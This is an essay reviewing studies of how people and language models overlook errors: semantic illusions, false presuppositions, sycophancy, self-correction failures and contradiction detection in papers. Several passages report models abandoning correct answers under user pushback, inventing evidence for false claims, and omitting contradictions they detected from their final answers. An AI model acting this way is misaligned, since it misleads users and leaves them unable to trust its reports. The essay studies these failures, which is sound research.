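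A reader who doesn't know which figure in a paper is wrong has to check them all. Suppose a paper contains 100 figures that can be checked against others, and each check takes 30 seconds. The reader would need 50 minutes, nearly half of the 109 minutes that untrained *BMJ* reviewers spent on an entire review, and most of the checks would find nothing. Nobody can recalculate a p-value in their head, which may be why so many wrong ones get published. A reviewer who skips these checks to think about the study's design may be making a sensible choice.

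Readers may miss contradictions because they trust the authors, but the evidence for this is thin. A later analysis that combined several stem-cell trials included the paper with 39 contradictions, and its assessment of the paper's quality showed no sign that anyone had noticed them. Authors may also check their own results less carefully when these turn out as hoped. Nuijten and colleagues found gross inconsistencies in 1.56 percent of the p-values that articles reported as significant and in 0.97 percent of those reported as nonsignificant. That difference could also arise if authors round borderline values down on purpose, or if journals prefer to publish papers whose errors make a result significant.

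In the *BMJ* trial, some reviewers discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Some of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others realised that someone had tampered with them, so they searched harder for errors.

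## Do language models fall for the same illusions as people?

In 2022, a leading language model missed the errors in questions like the Moses question about as often as people do. Its successors caught most of them in the same test. Models still have trouble with longer, more natural questions that assume something false, especially when the user sounds sure of it.

Like the Moses question, these tests use factual errors, so they don't show how well a model compares two statements in a text.

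### Semantic illusions in early models

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 50 newly written semantic illusions. One was the question of which famous artist designed the Sagrada Familia, a church "located in Madrid", when it is actually in Barcelona. If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí", the researchers reset it and asked where the church was. They counted the model as having fallen for the illusion only if it then correctly answered Barcelona.

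This check made a large difference for small models. The small GPT-3-babbage lacked the knowledge or gave a nonsensical answer 52 percent of the time. The larger GPT-3-davinci-003 did so only 10 percent of the time, but it overlooked the error in 72 percent of the questions. A model can show the illusion only if it has enough knowledge to recognize the story.

| Who answered | Caught the error |
|---|---|
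| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 18% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to check the question for invalid assumptions | 54% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 74% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 88% |
| People | 26% |

The 455 people in the comparison overlooked the error 64 percent of the time. With only 50 questions, the gap between 64 and 72 percent could be due to chance. The paper describes the knowledge check only for the models, so some people may have missed errors because they didn't know the correct facts.

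Size probably doesn't explain the jump from GPT-3 to ChatGPT-3.5, because OpenAI built ChatGPT-3.5 by further training a GPT-3 model. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that more extensive preference training may have helped, but OpenAI had published too little for them to be sure.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* reported much worse results for ChatGPT. The researchers tested the January 2023 version and Vicuna, a small open model, on 54 trivia questions, running each question 1,000 times. They told the models to answer the question or, if they noticed an error, to say "wrong". ChatGPT reported 13 percent of the wrong words that were close in meaning to the right one and 17 percent of the more distant ones. It never reported an error in a correct question. Vicuna reported about 2 percent of either kind of wrong word.

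People show the same pattern, but ChatGPT's four-point difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out questions that earlier papers had printed as examples. The model could have seen those questions in training.

ChatGPT caught 74 percent of the errors in one study and less than a fifth in the other, and neither figure describes current models. It's unclear why the results are so far apart, because the studies used different questions, versions of ChatGPT and instructions, and only Hagendorff's team tested the model's knowledge.

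ChatGPT also repaired odd sentences much as people do. Given "The mother gave the candle the daughter", it inferred 92 percent of the time that the daughter received something. It made the equivalent repair only 56 percent of the time for "The mother gave the daughter to the candle". This difference makes sense on the noisy-channel account, because writers are more likely to leave out "to" than to insert it by mistake.

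### Measuring surprise instead of asking

A researcher can also test a model without asking it anything, by measuring how improbable it finds a sentence. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, did this with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and the same GPT-3 model that had overlooked 72 percent of the errors. They used two measures:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

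perplexity of a sentence = 2^(average surprisal of its words)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3. If every word in a sentence has a surprisal of 3, the sentence has a perplexity of 8. (BERT and RoBERTa also use the words that follow, so they need a variant of these formulas.)

The researchers compared sentences that people wrongly find acceptable with similar sentences that people reject. A model shares the illusion if it assigns a higher probability to the first kind.

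| Illusion | What is wrong with it | Models that shared it |
|---|---|---|
| "More people have been to Russia than I have" | It compares a number of people with one person | BERT and RoBERTa, by perplexity only |
| "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" | Taken literally, it recommends ignoring head injuries | RoBERTa and GPT-3, by surprisal only |
| "The hunter who no villager trusted will ever shoot a bear" | "Ever" needs a "no" that applies to the hunter | All four, by surprisal only |

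No model showed the human pattern consistently, partly because the two measures often gave conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues don't know why they conflicted, but perplexity averages over every word in the sentence, so it can hide a large effect at one word or pick up differences unrelated to the illusion.

The absence of an illusion is also hard to interpret. A model may avoid the illusion in the head-injury sentence because it interprets the words literally, or because it can't process so many negatives. The second explanation is plausible, since all four models rated sensible sentences with "too trivial to not be" as worse than senseless ones. Some sentences about the hunter that don't fool people also misled the models.

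These results don't conflict with the GPT-3 model's answers about Madrid. The illusions are different, and a probability doesn't show how a model interprets a sentence or would answer a question about it.

More recent evidence from answers does show a resemblance. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct answer changed too. People and 46 open models made similar mistakes.

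### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. The Moses question presupposes that Moses took the animals aboard, so tests with false presuppositions are the nearest current equivalent of semantic illusions. The questions in these tests are usually longer, though, and the false part is often a belief that people hold.

In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote such questions for cancer patients. In one, the user's 70-year-old mother has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have told her that she will get no treatment. The user asks what to expect. A typical answer described end-of-life care without mentioning that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

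Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the models, fully corrected fewer than 30 percent of the false presuppositions. GPT-4-Turbo corrected 15.4 percent, although cancer specialists had rated its answers to real patients' questions at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for social workers' answers. Giving good medical advice and correcting a patient's mistakes are apparently different skills.

The low rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. They had models generate questions from 994 common myths and kept those that a model failed to correct. Doctors then checked a selection, which left 585. The results therefore show how models handle difficult cases and don't measure how often models mislead patients.

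In a newer version of the study, Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet still corrected no more than 43 percent of false presuppositions. An optimized warning in the prompt raised the rate to 80 percent, but also caused false alarms on 41 percent of 150 questions that had no false presupposition.

That trade-off would be bad in ordinary use. About a quarter of the questions collected from a Reddit forum rest on a false presupposition, according to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026). If the same were true of 1,000 patient questions, the warning would produce about 200 justified corrections and 308 unjustified ones.

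### Does reasoning help?

In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models that reason in writing before they answer check a question's assumptions. They turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile, the neutral version asked the model to verify the claim. The mildest presupposition began "It has come to my attention that", and the demand was for a report confirming the claim.

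Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false claims. The table shows how often models rejected a false claim.

| Model | Neutral question, with reasoning | Demand for a report, with reasoning | Demand for a report, reasoning off or minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8% | 29.6% | 15.5% |
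| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9% | 52.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% | 63.3% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | 58.8% | 45.3% |

A demand for a report is also an instruction, so some of these failures look more like obedience than an illusion. The mildest presupposition more closely resembles the Moses question, and it lowered the reasoning models' rejection rates by about 5 to 10 percentage points.

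Strong phrasing made models more likely to agree with true claims too. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 80.3 percent of true claims when the question was neutral and 91.4 percent when the user demanded a report. The user's confidence seems to make the model more likely to agree whether or not the claim is true.

Some of the benefit of reasoning likewise came from a general shift, in this case towards rejecting claims, whether true or false. With reasoning, the small model Qwen 3 8B rejected 12.5 percentage points more of the false claims but accepted 7 points fewer of the true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash got better at both rejecting false claims and accepting true ones.

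### Newer models

Results for newer models vary widely. Arena, a site that compares AI models, describes a test called BullshitBench, in which Peter Gostev gave models 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. Three judge models classified each answer as clearly rejecting the question, raising some doubts or accepting it. The share of clear rejections ranged from 2 to 91 percent across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

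OpenAI's models improved from 12 percent for GPT-4o to 48 percent for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's improved most, from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More reasoning didn't reliably help and made several model families worse. Arena suggests that training models to solve problems may teach them to try to solve whatever they are given.

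Arena's summary contains a locally fluent contradiction. It lists Claude models in the top 11 places, the lowest at 74 percent, but then reports 78 percent for a model from Alibaba, which would rank that model above the lowest Claude model.

Models do better with some well-known falsehoods. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

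### Failing to notice or going along?

A model that accepts a false premise may not know the relevant fact, may know it but fail to notice the conflict, or may notice the conflict and go along with the user anyway. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines it strictly, as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false, and therefore tests only facts that a model judges correctly.

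Checking that a model knows the relevant facts rules out ignorance, but it can't show whether the model noticed the error when answering. Many of the tests above can't show this either. A critique titled *BullshitBench v2* argues that Gostev's scores mix the ability to detect nonsense with response style, because they reward a flat refusal to engage and penalize a model that sees the problem but tries to be helpful.

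Another method is to ask the same question with and without the user's false belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) treats a change from a correct to an incorrect answer as consistent with sycophancy, and counts a change from correct to "uncertain" separately. The table of false claims allows a similar comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 84 percent of the claims when asked neutrally and 58.8 percent when the user demanded a report, so for at least a quarter of the claims, it failed to use knowledge it had shown in its neutral answers.

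Even this doesn't prove that the model detected the error and complied anyway. Only the neutral question prompts the model to verify the claim, so when it is told to write a report, it may never check the claim at all.

Researchers can test for noticing more directly by asking a model whether a question's premise is sound. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* did this with five models and the Reddit questions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and questions with a false premise 0.84. The five models scored between 0.43 and 0.67 at telling the two kinds of question apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nobody was pressing the models to agree, so they seem to have failed because they didn't notice the false premises or didn't know they were false.

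The clearest sign that a model is going along with someone is that it gives the right answer and then abandons it. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes a model that denied that swimming right after eating causes dangerous cramps, kept that answer through three rounds of objections and then abandoned it. *SPINE* (2026) tests for this with 100 questions, scoring every reply on whether it corrects the false premise and whether it endorses it. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that all 15 models in a study by UNESCO and University College London abandoned a significant share of their correct answers about the climate when researchers objected, mostly at the first objection.

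A single answer can also contain evidence of both. *XYBench*, from the Allen Institute for AI, tested five models on requests built on a mistaken approach, such as how to thicken frosting that is sliding off warm cupcakes. GPT-5 mentioned a fix for the real problem in 71 percent of its answers to programming questions, slightly more often than the top human answers did (67 percent). But it focused on the real problem in only 41 percent, compared with 55 percent for people, so its answers often included the right solution but focused mostly on the wrong one.

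Researchers can look for the error in a reasoning model's written reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that also process images, grades the reasoning and the final answer separately for signs of giving in. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57 percent of them. In 43 percent, the model picked out supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, which looks more like going along with the claim than failing to notice the error. About 12 percent contained invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. If the reasoning never mentions the error, it remains unclear whether the model missed it, because a model may detect a problem without writing it down.

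## Why do language models pass contradictions they are able to detect?

Language models sometimes write false statements that they reject when asked about them separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues found many examples in ChatGPT and GPT-4 (*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, 2023). In one, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

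Language models pass contradictions they are able to detect partly because of how they write and partly because of how they check what is already written.

### How an early error spreads

A model chooses each token to fit the text so far, including what it has just written. Zhang and colleagues chose 1,500 yes-or-no questions that make this risky, about prime numbers, American senators and connecting flights. Both models they tested gave "yes" or "no" as their first word more than 95 percent of the time.

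Checking whether a large number is prime takes more sequential steps than a model can carry out while producing a single token, so the first word of GPT-4's answer was often little better than a guess. After it answered "No" for 9,677, the most fitting continuation was a pair of factors. Because 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 made them up.

GPT-4 answered only 17 percent of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40 percent. All the questions on a topic had the same correct answer, so a habit of answering "no" to questions about prime numbers, for example, could account for much of the low accuracy. But when the researchers extracted the false claims from the explanations and showed them to the same model in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognized 87 percent of them as false and ChatGPT 67 percent.

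The models' answers to the flight questions come closest to an internal contradiction. Each question listed 12 flights between 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another. The models often described a route that included a flight missing from the list.

Both models did much better when the question ended with "Let's think step by step", which led them to reason before answering. They got none of the senator questions wrong, at most 10 percent of the prime number questions, and at most 30 percent of the flight questions. But a wrong step could still lead to a wrong answer, just as a wrong first word had. When GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its explanation nearly always contained a false claim that it could identify as false in a new conversation.

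Errors also make further errors more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In each turn, the researchers named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and checked its answer in turn 100. They counted that answer as correct if the model had added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

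The more errors the history contained, the more often the models added wrongly. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. The models seem to have got the next sum right by ignoring the earlier errors, which left those errors uncorrected.

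### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears in their own output. Tsui presented questions with wrong answers, such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and "The answer is 3", in two ways. In one, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer. In the other, the user asked only the question, and Tsui inserted the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

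In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user's sentence at some length and suggested counting blocks. When the same sentence appeared in its own reply, it stopped there without correcting the error.

Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own output ÷ share corrected in the user's message)

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 65.2 percent of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message and 1.9 percent when it was in its own output. Its blind spot, the relative drop between these two rates, was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97 percent.

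The blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across 14 open models without reasoning training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's output, the blind spot shrank by 89.3 percent. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in own output | Own output, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial, such as 1 + 1 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
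| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to correct most of these answers.

Individual models differed widely from the averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of the errors in its own output, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off corrected 0.4 percent. The blind spot also appears in closed models. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent.

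Tsui attributes this failure to how rarely models see corrections in training. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in collections of example answers that developers use to train models. In five collections of ordinary answers, the typical answer contained none. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so a model trained on those answers learns not to stop halfway and take something back.

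To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. Nearly all of the examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model probably picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematical knowledge. Part of the drop occurred because the model became slightly worse at correcting users, but most of it was a real improvement. In school mathematics, the model corrected 36 percent of the errors in its own output, up from 2 percent before the training.

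Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-14B can work with or without reasoning. On average over the three sets of questions, it corrected 12 percent of the errors in its own output with reasoning off, 87 percent with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84 percent with reasoning on.

Tsui also examined the activations of two small models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They differed consistently between the two versions of a question. When he shifted them towards their values for a user's message, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 31 percent of the errors in its own school mathematics, up from 2 percent. "Wait" hardly changed the activations, so it seems to work in some other way.

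Tsui's experiment doesn't establish that models trust themselves more than they trust users. He acknowledges that his design can't separate who wrote the error from where it appears in the conversation. Some of the blind spot may just be a tendency to stop once the answer looks complete, since a finished answer, unlike a user's message, doesn't call for a reply.

The 64.5 percent also applies only to planted errors. When Tsui took errors that small models had made themselves and put them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. In most of these cases, the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the error. Zhang and colleagues found that models recognized errors much more often, but they chose questions where a wrong answer would rest on an easily checked claim, and then asked about that claim.

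Tsui's results also don't show what "Wait" does to a correct answer, because every question in his tests came with a wrong answer. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research in which models sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones when they tried to correct themselves.

### How small models check a sum

The blind spot concerns a model's own output, but models also pass errors in text they didn't write. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked inside four small models to see how they check sums.

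The researchers used short word problems, such as how many apples Jane has. Each came with a solution that stated a sum and then a conclusion, and the model had to complete a final sentence by calling the solution valid or invalid. They put the error in the sum, the conclusion, or both. The table shows the models' accuracy. A model scored only if it rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct version.

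| Solution | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." | 60.5% | 99.0% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." | 59.0% | 98.5% | 86.4% | 89.4% |
| "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." | 12.4% | 3.4% | 12.3% | 41.0% |

The four models usually caught an error that appeared once but usually missed one that was repeated. Qwen2.5-Math, which has extra training in mathematics, was the best at catching single errors and the worst at catching repeated ones.

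To explain this, the researchers had to find the parts of the models that produce the verdict. A language model processes each token in a stack of layers, 28 or 32 of them in these models, and each layer works with the activations from the layer below. The layers contain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. Activation patching tests what a particular component does:

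1. Run the model on a solution with an error, which it calls invalid, and save the activations.
2. Run it on the matching solution without the error, which it calls valid.
3. Run it on the correct solution again, but replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.

If the verdict moves towards "invalid" in the third run, that component helps detect the error. Testing every connection between components this way would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated the effects with a faster method. They found that less than 0.1 percent of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' verdicts.

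Many of these connections involved middle-layer attention heads that compare the digits of the sum with those of the conclusion. The researchers call them consistency heads. When the sum is 13 and the conclusion is 16, the heads match the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. When both numbers are 16, all the digits match, as they do in a correct solution.

To test whether the verdict depends on these heads, the researchers gave the models solutions with a repeated error. They replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B) with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. All four models then caught far more of the repeated errors, because the replacement made matching digits look as if they didn't match, not because the models had become better at arithmetic.

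All four models predicted the right result of every sum in the test, so trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain why they accepted 16.

Models seem to compute the correct result too late to use it in checking. Bertolazzi and colleagues trained simple programs, called probes, to read the correct result from a model's activations at each layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, after the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13. Activations pass upwards from layer to layer, so a check in the middle layers can't use a result that is ready only near the top.

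The researchers then made the result available earlier by copying activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the probes could read the correct result, and adding them to layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, and the model remained about as good at catching lone errors. Two of the other models also improved significantly with the same change, but Llama-3.2-3B did not.

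Phi-3-Mini also fits the explanation. It was the only model in which the probes could often recover the correct result from the middle layers, and it caught more repeated errors than the other three models. With only four models, though, this could be a coincidence.

These are very small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They added only single-digit numbers and had to give a verdict without writing out their working. Larger models may check sums differently, and the researchers' faster method may have missed some of the components involved.

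Some evidence suggests that the gap between computing and checking extends to harder sums. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on models adding three-digit numbers. Using the probes, they could recover the correct answer from the activations even when the model gave a wrong one. Other probes predicted with over 90 percent accuracy whether the model's answer would be right, and they also worked on written solutions to word problems. These results show that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

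### What written reasoning changes

Writing out the sum should close this gap. Once a model has written "5 + 8 = 13", the 13 is part of the text, so it enters at the first layer when the model produces the next token. A consistency head can then compare it with the 16 in the solution. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how a model processes its own output.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, compared models with and without reasoning training on contradictory directions. They described how far each place on an imaginary map lay from the next, but the descriptions could not all be true. The model had to work out where one place lay in relation to another, or report that the information was inconsistent. GPT-4o reported the contradiction in 15 percent of 380 trials, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model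 from 2025, did so in 99 percent.

Every model seems to have been told to give a step-by-step analysis, so GPT-4o probably wrote out its steps too. If so, this is weaker evidence for written reasoning than it looks, because o4-mini also had training in how to reason that GPT-4o lacked.

GPT-4o may also have been unable to detect the contradiction. In another test, Lin and colleagues gave the models the same kind of directions without a contradiction and counted how often the models misjudged where one place was relative to another.

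| Model | Reported the contradiction | Wrong east–west positions, consistent map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 58.4% | 26.7% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 91.3% | 6.3% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 98.9% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o got most of the positions wrong even when the directions were consistent. A model that can't work out where the places are is unlikely to notice that the directions contradict each other. The ranking in the first column may therefore largely reflect how well the models follow a long chain of directions.

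The test had two other weaknesses. It contained no consistent maps, so a model that called every map inconsistent would have scored 100 percent. The trials may also all have used the same contradictory map, since there were 380 of them, exactly the number of ordered pairs among the 20 places on the other test's map.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) provides better evidence that models pass contradictions despite having the necessary skill. It tested 16 open models on chains of logical steps, some very long or padded with irrelevant statements. Models that could follow these chains still failed when one premise contradicted the others. The two larger models without reasoning training missed almost every contradiction, usually following the chain to its end and answering "True". The reasoning models did better, but none reached the paper's standard of 95 percent.

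A reasoning model may also find a contradiction and not report it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, given a problem with conflicting conditions, identified the conflict and checked it repeatedly in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. The same happened with o3-mini and o4-mini. A user who sees only the final answer would think the model had not noticed the conflict.

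A model's activations sometimes show signs of an error that its written reasoning does not. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to distinguish reasoning that would end in a wrong answer from reasoning that would end in a right one. It covered nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. Given one example of each kind, a probe on the first step alone would correctly pick the one headed for a wrong answer 79 percent of the time. The written reasoning showed the difference much less clearly, expressing an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right.

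The paper calls this hidden error awareness, but that may be too strong. The signal was present before any error appeared in the text, so it may indicate only that the problem is hard for the model. Four attempts to use the signal to correct the reasoning also failed. In one, inserting activations from correct reasoning into wrong reasoning made the output incoherent. Supplying the correct sum to Qwen2.5-1.5B worked much better, perhaps because the researchers knew exactly what information the check was missing.

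### Do people and models fail in the same way?

People and small models both accept numbers that seem to agree instead of doing the calculation. A reader may miss the error in "240 patients, 150 women and 80 men" because the numbers look about right, and Qwen2.5-1.5B accepts "5 + 8 = 16" because 16 also appears in the next sentence. This resembles the partial matching behind the Moses illusion.

Partial matching compares meanings, so a reader can accept Moses in place of Noah, whereas consistency heads compare digits, so they can tell 13 from 16 however similar the amounts. A model with such heads should be good at noticing that a report gives the average wait as 24 days on one page and 26 on another, which a person could easily miss. The heads would be little help with the incorrect total of 240 patients, because the correct total, 230, doesn't appear in the text. These are predictions from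 the sums about apples, and nobody seems to have tested them on whole reports.

Most readers who accept a wrong total probably never added up the numbers, whereas the small models computed the right result, but too late to use it in the check. In this respect the models are more like Singer's readers, who slowed down at inconsistencies without noticing them, although they apparently knew the facts.

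The comparison with Singer's readers is weaker for the hidden signals in written reasoning. Readers slow down in response to the inconsistent sentence when they reach it, but the models' signal came before the error.

Limited memory is a good explanation for some human misses, since having to remember six digits weakened readers' reactions to contradictions. It doesn't explain why GPT-4 invented flights, because the model had the full list of 12 at every step and could usually identify an invented flight as missing from the list when the researchers asked about it.

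People may also check less once they agree with a conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants who agreed with a model's answer found fewer of the errors in its reasoning. This resembles the way GPT-4 defended its own "No", but the finding is only a correlation, and some participants may have agreed because they had missed the errors.

Tsui compares the self-correction blind spot to people's tendency to overlook their own biases, but he considers the resemblance superficial. He attributes the models' blind spot to the polished answers in their training data. People may still be part of the cause, since they wrote many of those answers and preferred them without visible mistakes.

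A one-word prompt led Tsui's models to make most of the corrections they had been missing, whereas Baker and Anderson's students found no more inconsistencies when they were told to look for them. The tasks were very different, but the contrast suggests that the models failed to correct themselves largely out of habit.

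## How many contradictions do models find in long documents?

The experiments on sums and self-correction mostly used texts a few lines long, which give a model little to compare. A research paper contains hundreds of statements, and detection rates in tests on papers have varied widely. The two open models that Alharbi tested caught 12.1 percent of the planted errors in an ordinary review. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) trained a small model to review papers, and it caught 27 percent. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 percent. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) reached almost the same rate with papers from eight fields.

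ContraDoc, an early benchmark by Li, Raheja and Kumar (2024), uses shorter documents. They are news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories, and about half contain a planted contradiction. Tan and colleagues used these documents to test GPT-4o. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave them to GPT-6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, which caught 69 percent of the contradictions.

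These percentages don't measure the same thing, because the studies differ in what they planted, which models they used and what they asked the models to do.

| Study | Planted errors | Best system | Task | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | 145 in 55 AI papers | Two older open models, averaged | Ordinary review | 12% |
| Alharbi | The same | The same | Review with an instruction to cross-check | 22% |
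| Fang and colleagues | One in each of 115 papers | Small model trained to review | Review | 27% |
| Teo and colleagues | 1,164 in copies of 257 AI papers | Claude Sonnet 4, four reviews pooled | Review after repeated reading | Over 70% of those in main claims |
| Litvak | 100 in 10 psychology papers, some made by deleting text | GPT-5.5 | Review | 71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Several kinds in 24 papers | GPT-5.5 | Run a list of checks on each passage | 72% |
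| Liu and colleagues | One in each of 449 shorter documents | GPT-6 Sol | Say whether the document contradicts itself | 69% |

### Main claims and details

Teo and colleagues wanted to know whether models catch the contradictions that matter most to a paper. When they asked a model to plant contradictions in randomly chosen sentences, some landed in the abstract and others in trivial details. They therefore developed a way to measure how central each one was:

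1. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a network of claims, evidence, methods and other points, with links showing which points supported which.
2. The researchers counted the links between each point and the nearest main claim. Main claims had a distance of 0, and the most remote points had a distance of 8.
3. They picked one point at each distance, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the paragraph it came from to contradict it.
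4. They put each contradiction into a separate copy of the paper.

One paper presented its improved algorithms as needing no more computation than the originals, but the rewritten paragraph said they needed more.

The team's own system, which used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did best of the four reviewing systems. It read each paper three times, first to outline it, then to take detailed and critical notes, and finally to write the review. The team generated four reviews of each copy and counted a contradiction as caught if any of the four reviews identified it. The system caught more than 70 percent of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. The detection rate was lower for contradictions further from the main claims.

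One reason may be that authors repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of a main claim conflicts with several statements, while an experimental detail may appear only twice. Readers likewise catch more false details in main clauses than in subordinate ones. But a model may also detect a contradiction in a minor detail and omit it from a review as too minor to mention.

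The competing systems all used OpenAI models, so the team tested how much of their own system's advantage came from the choice of model. When they put Claude Sonnet 4 into one of the other systems, that system's detection rate rose considerably but stayed well below that of their own. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the whole paper, because the original version cut papers off after 6,500 tokens and the version with Claude didn't.

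### Numbers, p-values and trends

Alharbi tested two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on papers submitted to an AI conference in September 2025, too late for either model to have seen them in training. Both models were already old by the time of the study. The table shows how often they caught three kinds of error in an ordinary review of the papers' text, without the figures.

| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
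|---|---|---|
| A p-value or statistical claim that is invalid | 67% | 28% |
| A number in the abstract or introduction that differs from the results | 36% | 1% |
| A reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

A model can catch many of the p-value errors by reading a single sentence, such as one that says a method "significantly" outperforms another with a p-value of 0.08. To catch a changed number in the abstract, the model has to compare it with a sentence or table several pages later.

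Qwen2.5-VL almost never noticed when a paper gave two values for one quantity, although the small models that checked arithmetic problems about apples had components for comparing digits, which suggested that this should be easy. If larger models have such components too, the components apparently don't help unless something prompts the model to compare the two numbers. The small models had to judge a short solution, whereas a model writing a review can fill it with other comments and never compare the numbers.

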